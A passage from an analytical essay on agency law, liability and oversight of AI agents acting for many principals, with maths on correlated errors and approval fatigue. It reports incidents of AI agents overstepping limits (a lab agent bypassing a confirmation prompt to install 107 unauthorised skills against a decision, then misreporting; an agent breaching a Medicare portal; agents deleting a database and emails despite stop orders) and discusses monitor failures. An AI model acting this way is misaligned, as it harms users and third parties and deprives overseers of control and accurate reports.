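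The opposite problem arises when one system acts for many principals. If it makes one payment for each of ten thousand employers, each employer sees only its own payment, and nobody entitled to object sees the series. The provider may see it, but the provider's silence isn't evidence of what the employers want.

A principal's silence can count as approval of an agent's acts, even if the principal never knew about them. The court's summary of *Ocean Acc. & Guarantee Corp., Ltd., v. Denner* allows this presumption after long silence if the principal "knew or should have known" about the acts. If software logs everything it does, "should have known" could cover thousands of entries that the principal never opened. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, suits AI agents better because it requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

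Principals are also choosing to supervise their agents less. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the new default lets tasks run longer without interruption.

### Emergencies every day

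An emergency excuses guessing what someone would want, partly because emergencies are rare and nobody could have planned for them. Suppose one office task in 5,000 has an urgent deadline and a principal who can't be reached. A human assistant who does 2,000 tasks a year meets such a case every two and a half years. An AI system that does a million tasks a day meets 200 of them daily. By the second week, its provider should expect these cases, and it could have asked every customer at sign-up what to do when they arise.

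Speed also affects what counts as being unable to reach someone. A ship's master might have waited weeks for a letter. Software that checks for a reply every second can record 600 failed attempts while the employer is away for ten minutes. Courts would do better to ask how long the agent could have waited before the deadline than to count its attempts.

Kolt notes that a human agent may appoint a subagent in an emergency if the principal can't be reached and the principal's interests need protection. Some AI agents can create other agents to help with a task, so one that wrongly believes there is an emergency could create several more to act on the same mistake.

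### The limits of monitoring

Supervision is the usual way to catch what a principal would otherwise miss. Kolt describes monitoring as a way to narrow the gap between the agent's knowledge and the principal's. Employers supervise staff and hold performance reviews, while shareholders rely on audits and meetings. These methods are incomplete even for human agents, because the principal often lacks the skill to judge the work. Sometimes nobody can judge it at the time, as with an investment adviser's recommendation.

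Kolt expects capable AI agents to be costly to monitor because of their speed and scale. A provider can copy one trained system any number of times, and one platform can interact with billions of people. Agents may also do work that is hard to evaluate, such as running an online shop, and may act in ways nobody predicted.

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 payments needs 83 hours. Checking a random 500 takes about four hours and, if 1% of the payments are wrong, should reveal about five mistakes. The sample gives a rough estimate of the error rate but leaves about 95 mistakes undiscovered.

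Kolt quotes the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of relying on people to monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them. Close human oversight would also remove much of the reason for using an AI agent. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires such oversight in some settings.

Other AI agents could do the monitoring fast enough, an approach Kolt finds promising but potentially dangerous. The monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and if people come to trust them, a failure could do widespread damage. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent seems especially likely to miss the agent's mistakes. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent or punish them.

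### The mathematics of correlated error

Suppose copies of an AI agent face N decisions like the one about the grant fee in one night and get each one wrong with probability p. The expected number of errors is Np. The correlation between any two of the errors, r, affects how far the actual number is likely to be from Np. If r is 0, knowing about one error doesn't help predict another. If r is 1, either every decision is wrong or none is.

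Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of decisions contributes r times that amount, so

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With N = 10,000 and p = 1%, the mean is 100 errors whatever r is. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically strays from that mean:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
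|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 315 |
| 1 | about 995 |

At r = 0, there are between 80 and 120 errors on almost every night, and the provider can plan for them. At r = 0.1, the number can't vary evenly around 100, because it can't fall below zero. One pattern that fits is no errors on about ten nights in eleven and roughly 1,090 on the other. After ten nights without errors, a provider might well conclude that the agent was safe.

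The right value of r for office agents is uncertain. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) provides some evidence from repeated runs of the same tasks. It uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency between runs. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents, this ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model. If all 10,000 copies faced an identical task, r might lie in that range, and at 0.3 the standard deviation would be about 545. Employers' files and instructions differ, so r should normally be lower, but it would rise on a night when something affects many employers at once, such as a confusing new payment page at a large funder.

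*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates bias, a model's tendency to make the same mistake each time, from variance, its tendency to make inconsistent ones. Copies of a model share its biases, but their inconsistent mistakes partly cancel out across many users. An erratic model may therefore be less reliable for one employer but less likely to fail 10,000 employers on the same night. Agents that communicate can also spread a mistake, as did the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

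Using models from several providers reduces correlated errors less than one might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. The size of this excess is hard to measure because difficult questions can also cause models to err together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that estimates depend on how researchers account for that difficulty.

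### A tolerable error rate as a policy

A human assistant who decides on 100 fees a year and gets 1% of them wrong makes about one mistake a year. The employer finds it on the card statement and explains what should have happened, and most employers would keep the assistant. A provider that deploys an AI agent with the same error rate at 10,000 companies is setting a policy for all of them. If the agent makes one such decision a night at each company, the provider can predict that about 100 companies a night will lose 400 dollars each, so it can hardly dismiss the losses as occasional slips.

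Correlation doesn't change the average loss of 40,000 dollars a night. It matters only if 1,090 errors on one night are worse than about 100 on each of eleven nights, which is often the case. A bank that can reverse 100 payments in a morning may not be able to reverse 1,090, and a small funder may already have spent the money.

Shared errors can also leave a person without an alternative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the worker whom every employer rejects because they all use the same algorithm. If the employers judged independently, the next one might make the right decision. For the same reason, a second opinion does little for a patient if both opinions come from copies of one model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized this concern in 2021. A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker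 and still leave society worse off than independent judges who are individually less consistent.

Insurance works best when errors are independent, because an insurer with more customers can then predict its costs more accurately. Suppose each decision has a probability p = 1% of being wrong, and r is the correlation between errors in any two decisions. At r = 0, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 10% of the mean for 10,000 decisions and 1% for a million. For any r above 0, the ratio of standard deviation to mean can't fall below √(r(1 − p)/p), however many customers there are. At r = 0.1, that minimum is about 315%.

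Insurers already worry about AI errors that cause many losses at once. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that the industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. The insurer WR Berkley reportedly proposed excluding any claim resulting from the use of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents. Without insurance or a backstop, people harmed by a widely repeated error could recover only what the provider could pay.

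### Twelve minutes in a university laboratory

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents. The main agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and had unrestricted command-line access. An oversight agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its work.

The head of the laboratory had asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation", but the oversight agent objected that nobody had looked into the security risks, and the head decided not to install it for now. The oversight agent relayed the decision in a message telling the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged it. Six hours later, the head sent the main agent a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion only.

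| Time after the thread | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–3 minutes | The agent presents the tool as the solution to the laboratory's technical problems. The head replies "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent announces that it will install the tool "with your approval" and starts at once. |
| 4 minutes | The agent bypasses a confirmation prompt and installs 107 unauthorised skills (add-ons for particular tasks), each in its own directory. This overwrites the registry that listed the laboratory's 17 original skills. |
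| 7 minutes | The agent installs a program for the whole system. |
| 10 minutes | The agent tries to install another program with administrator rights, and the system blocks it. |
| 12 minutes | The head asks what it is installing and tells it to stop. The agent stops. |
| 18 hours | The oversight agent finds and removes the system-wide program, but misses the 107 directories and the damaged registry. |
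| 3 days | A full forensic review finds both. |

The agent had no implied authority to install the tool. The head had decided against it that day, and one ambiguous word was not enough to reverse that decision. Even if "continué" had approved the first attempt, it could hardly have covered system-wide changes or administrator rights.

The head was in the conversation throughout, which is closer supervision than most office agents get. The agent stopped when ordered to, but by then the 107 directories had been on the computer for eight minutes. The order may still have prevented something worse. Cuadros and Maiga think the agent's next steps would probably have given it access to email, calendars and cloud services.

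The agent's own report was little help in finding the damage. The agent told the oversight agent that the installation had failed because a program was missing, but did not mention that the installation was unauthorised. It described its actions as a violation only in a later interview. Cuadros and Maiga rely mainly on the logs instead.

They partly credit the use of different models for what the oversight agent did find. The agent also hadn't read the thread, and another copy of Gemini that had read it might have seen nothing wrong with the installation.

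This was one incident in an unusually permissive setting. The main agent had instructions both to ask first about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking", and no rule covered software installation. Cuadros built and ran the system, so he was investigating his own laboratory. The study can't show how often such incidents happen. The logs from about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access contained nothing comparable, so a short trial would have given no warning.

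### How autonomy reduces the chance to intervene

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. One incident could involve several kinds. The most common was boundary violation, in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. It occurred in 261 incidents (38%).

The researchers also classified each incident by the agent's autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part at each step. In the other 242, the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. Boundary violations made up 38% of the incidents in each group.

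The two groups differed much more in whether users had a chance to intervene. In 60 incidents, users could see that something was wrong but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. Of these, 54 were high-autonomy incidents. This was 22% of all high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% for low-autonomy incidents. Users had no easy way to pause, redirect or constrain the agent in 15% of high-autonomy incidents and 10% of the others.

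These percentages describe publicly reported incidents, not how often agents fail in use. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts and note that most high-autonomy incidents come from later years, when systems were more capable. So the equal shares of boundary violations don't prove that autonomy has no effect on overstepping.

Individual cases show how little time a user may have to stop an agent. A coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Another user noticed an agent deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and shut it down. By then, she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

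Lovable's agent, which builds websites and apps for users, made a correlated error of the kind the formula describes. It wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

### What software can do better

Once Lovable knew about the flaw, it could correct the agent for every future customer, whereas correcting a profession requires thousands of people to hear about a mistake, accept the correction and change their habits. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists easier maintenance and greater predictability among the benefits of building many agents on one model.

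The ability to correct every copy of an agent at once is a strong reply to concerns about repeated errors when mistakes would otherwise continue for years. It is a weaker reply when the damage happens in seconds, because correcting the agent doesn't restore a database or repair applications that are already running. The total damage depends on how many errors the copies make per hour and how many hours pass before someone notices. A faulty correction would also reach every copy.

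Complete automatic records, which few human assistants keep, should help people notice errors sooner. They help most when someone has decided in advance what to look for. The logs let Cuadros and Maiga reconstruct the Cincinnati incident almost minute by minute, but the damage went unnoticed for three days because the first review checked the installed programs and not the registry or the directories.

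The third reply is that human professionals also share mistakes, because they attend the same schools and follow the same guidelines. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a large trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs were more likely to die than those taking a placebo. Doctors' errors are therefore correlated too, and a fair comparison would measure doctors and AI agents on the same cases.

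Still, only some doctors adopted those drugs, and they did so over years, which limited the harm and gave researchers time to run the trial. A provider could also stagger adoption by giving a new version of its agent to 100 companies before the other 9,900. In the pattern with one bad night in eleven, the first bad night would then produce about 11 mistaken payments instead of 1,090. The first stage would have to last long enough to include a bad night, and even a month would miss one about 6% of the time.

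## What review by a court does, and when the law acts in advance

However carefully a provider introduces a new version of its agent, some mistaken payments will go out, and somebody then has to decide whether the agent was entitled to make them. For human agents and doctors, a court decides after the act whether they were entitled to do what they did. A check before the act would have to settle the same question or proceed without an answer.

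### What a court supplies

A court knows how the act turned out. When Mrs Mohr's surgeon chose to operate on her left ear, he had to estimate what the operation would do for her, while the jury could hear evidence of what it had done. An assistant who pays the grant fee doesn't know whether the funder will accept the application or whether the employer will mind, but a court reviewing the payment later would know both.

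A judge also has better evidence than almost anyone else who examines the same act. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A court can order a company to hand over its records and punish it for hiding them, whereas METR investigated the Hugging Face attack on terms that let OpenAI redact METR's report.

Each side can also have a lawyer who challenges the other's account. During METR's investigation, an AI analyst excused a deceptive act because the owner of the affected project might have approved it. In a trial, the owner's lawyer would have asked whether anyone had checked. The judge has no stake in the result, and neither side chooses or pays the judge.

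A successful claim can compensate the injured person, but courts are an expensive way to do it. In the economics dictionary entry *liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) cites estimates that legal fees, the parties' time and similar costs total a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance would compensate victims more cheaply, so in his view much of the case for liability rests on the incentive it gives people to take care.

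People outside the case can also learn from a published judgment what the law allows. After Marshall v. Curry and Murray v. McMurchy, Canadian hospitals could teach surgeons to remove a dangerous organ they came across but to leave a merely convenient operation until the patient woke. An AI developer could turn a ruling into training examples or instructions, and every copy of its agent could have them within days. Someone would still have to decide how far the ruling extends, since a judgment about a $400 fee doesn't settle what to do about a $6,000 subscription.

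Precedents accumulate only if cases reach a published judgment. Most parties settle, private arbitrators usually publish nothing, and the tribunal that decided Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada cannot bind other courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites another early case, Mobley v. Workday, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. That ruling concerns the company and does not decide what the software itself may do unasked.

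### Approval after the act

Many unauthorised acts never reach a court because the principal accepts them. Under section 4.01 of the *Restatement*, ratification gives an earlier act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The principal can ratify in words or by conduct, as when an employer keeps using a subscription that an assistant had no right to buy. The supplier can then hold the employer to the contract, and the employer normally cannot recover the price from the assistant. Section 4.07 rules out partial ratification, so the employer cannot keep the discounted first month and reject the rest of the year.

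Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. Suppose the AI agent reports "application filed, fee paid" without mentioning that it also signed the company up for a membership at 90 dollars a month. If the employer replies "great", that does not ratify the membership, although the funder might still have a claim based on apparent authority.

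The words about being unaware matter when software keeps long logs. An employer who knowingly approves forty entries unread, with one click, is aware that they don't know what the entries say. A court may well treat that employer as having accepted the risk.

Ratification is also a poor measure of how well an agent guesses. The endorsement test depends on what the principal would have said beforehand, but a principal who ratifies already knows the result and may find the act hard to undo. An employer will approve the fee after winning a $50,000 grant but may not after losing it, even though the agent had the same evidence in both cases. Approval can settle who bears a cost without showing that the agent should have the same discretion next time.

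### Delay, hindsight and harms nobody counts

Moffatt bought his ticket in November 2022 and received the tribunal's decision in February 2024, which is fast for litigation. In those fifteen months, an agent that made one payment decision a night at each of 10,000 companies would have made about 4.5 million decisions. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer questions about AI agents "slowly, retrospectively", and propose a legal register of agents with machine-readable rules that apply at the moment an agent acts.

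Knowing the outcome also distorts judgment. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a scenario in which a city could pay for a precaution against flooding. One group decided in advance whether the city should take the precaution, and 24% said yes. Another group read parallel evidence but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57% found the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight did not improve its judgments.

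Courts are supposed to judge an agent by what it could reasonably have believed when it acted, but the experiment suggests that people who know about the flood find this hard. The bias can also change what developers do. Shavell explains that when courts misjudge how much care someone took, people may take too much care to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A developer might therefore train its agent never to pay an unexpected fee, and customers would lose grants they wanted. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) compares courts and regulators on the assumption that both make mistakes. Regulators avoid the mistake of hindsight if they set the standard before anything has gone wrong.

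An AI agent's log could reduce the bias because it records what the agent had read by ten in the evening. A court could give assessors the file as it stood then and withhold the outcome. This would be awkward in an ordinary trial, where everyone knows that somebody lost money.

Courts also see only the harms that somebody notices and thinks worth a lawsuit. Shavell gives an example in which care costing one hundredth of the harm would prevent it, but a suit would cost more than the harm. In the grant fee case, suppose a 4-dollar confirmation screen would prevent a certain loss of 400 dollars, and suing costs 1,000. No customer would sue, so liability gives the developer no reason to spend the 4 dollars. If suing cost much less than the loss, the developer would add the screen and prevent the loss.

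Some acts are beyond repair by the time anyone can complain. A court could make someone pay for the database that a coding agent deleted at PocketOS, but it couldn't restore the data.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read program files and created a small test file on the server, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

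The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June, though it was already early on 19 June in eastern Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. |
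| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability. |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing. |

The government heard nothing for 84 days. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. An organisation that learned of an incident only from OpenAI could not have sued over it before OpenAI told it.

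The endorsement test helps little here because it depends only on what the principal would approve. Whether or not OpenAI would have welcomed the extra data, it had no right to give anyone access to a Medicare server. The injured party was outside the relationship between the agent and its principal, and courts exist partly to hear claims from such parties.

No court has heard this case. At a hearing on 6 October, a committee of 12 members of parliament questioned several technology companies about AI, including about copyright. The committee could gather evidence and recommend laws, but it could not find OpenAI liable, award damages or set a precedent. No opposing party had a right to search OpenAI's internal records. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation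 because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The hearing still had some effect, and sooner than a trial would have. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited to contact anyone because it wanted more facts. He said the company would in future notify people even if it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had by then warned the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

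On 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California filed a lawsuit over that attack and other incidents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A judgment on these allegations could take years.

Australia's government has decided to act in advance. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching mandatory safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,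 create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### When to wait for harm

Economists have a standard way of deciding when the state should set safety rules in advance and when it should make injurers pay afterward. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares the two approaches by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well. With AI agents, the answers to these questions differ for the software, its developer and its deployer (the company that puts the agent to work).

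Liability works best when the people who create a risk understand it better than officials do, because liability lets them choose their own precautions. A developer knows how it trained the model and how the model did in tests, and a deployer knows what the card is for and which payments are routine. The agent may have the most useful information when it acts, such as an email that arrived ten minutes earlier, but the threat of damages can't motivate it to use that information.

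So what the companies know about the risks favours liability for both, though less clearly for the developer. OpenAI held the records of the Medicare breach for almost two months before it knew what was in them. Shavell also argues that liability makes use of what victims know about how they were harmed, but Services Australia knew nothing about the breach. A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer might understand some risks better than any single developer does.

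The software cannot pay for anything. A large developer could easily refund one $400 fee but might not be able to pay thousands of large claims at once. A deployer may be a two-person firm that might be unable to cover the loss if its agent wipes a client's accounts. When injurers can't pay in full, they take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. The remedies Shavell lists include making someone with control over the injurer pay, requiring a minimum level of assets, regulating safety directly and using criminal penalties. Suing the company behind an AI agent is an example of the first, and Utah's requirement that Doctronic have adequate financial resources resembles the second.

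Victims are more likely to sue a deployer than a developer. Moffatt knew which airline had misled him and did not need to find out who built the chatbot. Secret harms and small losses seldom lead to a suit against anyone. Courts could in principle make up for this by raising damages in the cases they hear. If one victim in ten recovers, awards under Shavell's formula should be ten times the harm. For the hypothetical developer whose oversteps cost 20,000 dollars each, that means 200,000 dollars per successful claim. To set the multiple, a court would need to know how many victims never came forward, and the Medicare case shows how hard that is to find out.

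Whether liability or a check in advance is cheaper depends on how often things go wrong, because liability costs nothing to administer until somebody suffers harm, while a check costs something every time. Having a person spend 30 seconds on each of 10,000 payments a night would cost about 3,300 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. If 100 of those payments were wrong and the errors cost 40,000 dollars in total, recovering all of that through the courts could cost another 40,000. Checking would then be much cheaper, even if the checker caught only a quarter of the errors. But a stranger with 30 seconds may not recognise a payment that a particular employer would refuse. And if only one payment in 10,000 were wrong, the check would cost more than the error.

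Together, these factors support liability when a company's mistakes are visible and reversible and it can pay for them, and advance rules when the harm is hidden, permanent or larger than the company's assets. Most deployments involve both kinds of case. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), similarly finds that neither method is sufficient alone and that using both is generally better.

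The choice of liability rule also affects how widely companies use agents. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell shows that it will then do too much of the activity, because it ignores the cost of those accidents. If the best available agent still gets 1% of fees wrong, its provider can add another 10,000 customers and leave them with another 40,000 dollars of losses a night. Strict liability would make the provider pay for every accident, even when it had taken reasonable care. Whether the law should impose strict liability on deployers is still an open question. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could stop companies from using agents at all if there is no practical way to manage and insure the exposure.

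### Asking a court before an operation

Some medical acts are already reviewed in advance, and English courts have done this for patients who cannot consent. In re F, reported in 1990, concerned a 36-year-old woman with a severe mental disability who lived in a hospital. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient. Her doctors thought that pregnancy would be disastrous for her and that sterilisation was the only suitable form of contraception. F could not consent to the operation, and under English law at that time nobody else could consent for her, not even a judge. Her mother asked the court to declare that the operation would be lawful.

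The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the declaration and held that doctors may treat an adult who cannot consent if the treatment is in the patient's best interests. Lord Goff based this on necessity, the same principle that applied to the ships' masters and their cargo. It applies only when it is impracticable to communicate with the person and the action is one that a reasonable person would take in that person's best interests. It does not require a sudden emergency, since a patient may be permanently unable to decide.

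Doctors did not strictly need the declaration, but the judges thought they should seek one before a sterilisation of this kind. Lord Brandon pointed out that the operation is usually irreversible and takes away the ability to have children. He thought that family and doctors deciding alone would be more likely to decide wrongly or for improper reasons, and that a court's involvement would also protect the doctors from later claims. Lord Griffiths would have made court approval compulsory.

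The procedure keeps much of what a trial provides. A judge with no stake in the decision hears evidence, and in F's case the Official Solicitor, a public lawyer who represents people unable to conduct their own case, argued against the declaration. But the judge has to predict the outcome. The declaration settles only whether the operation is lawful without consent, so the patient can still sue for negligence if the surgeon performs it carelessly.

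Advance review also causes delays. In An NHS Trust v Y (2018), the doctors and family of a man with severe brain damage agreed that continuing to feed him artificially was no longer in his interests. He died before the UK Supreme Court could rule on whether they needed a court's approval to stop. It held that they did not need approval if everyone agreed and the hospital followed the law and professional guidance. Courts remain available for disputes and finely balanced cases.

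Lord Brandon's reasons are a useful guide to which unrequested actions should be checked beforehand, although a 400-dollar fee would not justify a court hearing. Deleting a company's only backups is irreversible and could destroy the business. Buying from a seller that pays the agent's provider raises the question of improper motive, even when the sum is small.

### Research on patients who cannot be asked

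A court can approve an operation only on a patient it knows about, but researchers who test treatments for cardiac arrest or severe bleeding don't know in advance who will need them. In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996), the US Food and Drug Administration created a "narrow exception" to the rule that research participants must consent. The exception is now in the Code of Federal Regulations at 21 CFR 50.24.

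eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out the conditions. An institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, has to approve the study with the agreement of a physician who is not otherwise taking part in it. The patients' lives must be in danger, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The patients must be unable to consent, with no time to ask their representatives and no reasonable way to identify them beforehand. The research must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, at a reasonable risk.

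Researchers must also work out how long after the injury the treatment could still help. Within that time, they must try to reach the patient's legal representative and, if they can, ask for consent. If no representative is available, they must try to give a family member the chance to object. They report these attempts to the board. The law on selling perishable goods requires a similar effort, but a judge examines it after the sale.

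Before the study starts, its organisers must consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from and publish the plan with its risks and expected benefits. An independent committee then monitors the incoming data. The patient, or failing that a representative or relative, must be told about the study as soon as feasible, and told that the patient can leave it without penalty. The organisers must also publish the results.

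The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, relied on this exception in the 2000s. Its 714 participants were trauma patients in shock, some of whom received the substitute in the ambulance. People could opt out by wearing a bracelet, but few residents of a city will hear of a study, let alone wear a bracelet in case of a car crash. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others. The difference could be due to chance. The product never reached the market. The safeguards did not guarantee that the patients would benefit, and critics disputed whether it was justified to give patients the substitute for hours after they arrived at a hospital that had real blood.

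This rule is closer than In re F to what a provider of AI agents would need, because it approves a procedure for many future cases rather than a single act. But the usual office agent would fail one of its conditions, because a provider has a list of its customers and can ask them, while researchers can't identify next month's accident victims.

The board's approval replaces the consent of patients who can't be asked. Consultation doesn't supply that consent, because a neighbour at a public meeting has no authority to agree for a stranger who will arrive by ambulance. The monitoring committee takes over part of a court's role by examining real outcomes, and it can do so in time to protect later patients. It doesn't compensate earlier patients, and the section has no rule on compensation or liability, so a harmed patient has to rely on whatever the study's sponsor offers or go to court. Approval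 also doesn't establish whether a particular ambulance crew followed the plan or whether the sponsor told the board everything it knew.

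## Substitutes for court review before an AI agent acts

The AI agent that finds the grant fee unpaid at ten in the evening has two hours to act, while a review board can spend weeks on a research plan. Any check on the payment must therefore be much faster and cheaper than a board or a court. The agent could ask its principal, follow rules the principal wrote earlier, or submit the payment to a second AI system. It could also leave the principal time to cancel or undo the payment. A more ambitious proposal is to write the relevant law into software that checks every act.

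### When to ask the principal

The simplest check is for the agent to show the principal what it proposes before acting. The software carries out the act only if the principal approves. If the agent describes the act honestly, approval also gives it actual authority, so a court would have little left to decide between principal and agent.

Asking takes the principal's time, so an agent needs a rule for when to do it. Let q be the chance that the principal would approve, C the cost of the act if it turns out to be unwanted, and k the cost of asking. An agent that acts without asking does something unwanted with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is (1 − q)C. Asking costs k whatever the answer is, and prevents that loss. The agent should therefore ask when

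(1 − q)C > k

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the employer would approve a purchase, an unwanted purchase would cost $500, and asking would take $5 worth of the employer's time. The expected loss from buying without asking is 0.1 × $500 = $50, ten times the cost of asking, so the agent should ask. If the agent is 99% sure and an unwanted purchase would cost only $20, the expected loss is 20 cents, so the agent should buy without asking.

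The agent may skip the question only when q is above 1 − k/C. For the 400-dollar grant fee and a 5-dollar interruption, the threshold is 98.75%. Few people could claim to know their employer that well, and an agent that makes this claim should be able to show a record of correct predictions.

C, the cost of an unwanted action, is higher when the action can't be undone. If the funder refunds fees within a day, an unwanted payment costs the employer perhaps 10 dollars' worth of trouble, and an agent that is 90% sure can pay without asking. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of a client's accounts, C includes the value of everything the company could have done with them. If C is 50,000 dollars and asking costs 5 dollars, the agent would have to be 99.99% sure before it could act without asking.

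The rule assumes that the principal's answer is informed, meaning that the principal understands what the act would do and thinks about it before clicking. If a principal who should refuse notices the problem only a fraction d of the time, asking prevents only that fraction of the loss, and the condition becomes d(1 − q)C > k. In the 500-dollar example, asking is worth 5 dollars only if d is above 10%.

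The rule also depends on someone answering in time. If nobody replies before midnight, the agent has to choose between paying and letting the deadline pass. Paying 400 dollars for a fair chance at a large grant may be an excellent bet, but that doesn't give the agent the authority to do it.

### Approval fatigue

Developers of coding agents have the best figures on how carefully people answer an agent's requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, which suggests they review a whole plan more carefully than a series of small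 requests.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt asked them to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With these rates for d in the 500-dollar example, asking early in the session costs 5 dollars and prevents an average loss of 8.50 dollars. Asking after the fiftieth prompt prevents an average loss of only 2.50 dollars, so it is no longer worth the cost. The dollar cost of a question should therefore include the value of the attention it takes away from later ones.

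An employer may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The study also comes from Anthropic, which published it to explain why it was replacing these prompts with automated review. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is reason to doubt that having an agent ask about everything will make it safe.

Users seem to complain more about agents that ask too little. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight communities on Reddit, a discussion site. They used a language model to find descriptions of agents handling a delegated task in ways the user did not expect. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts:

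| Failure | Number | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

These percentages are shares of the reported failures, so they don't mean that agents go beyond the task in 7.5% of jobs. People are also more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures those users had run into most often were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit.

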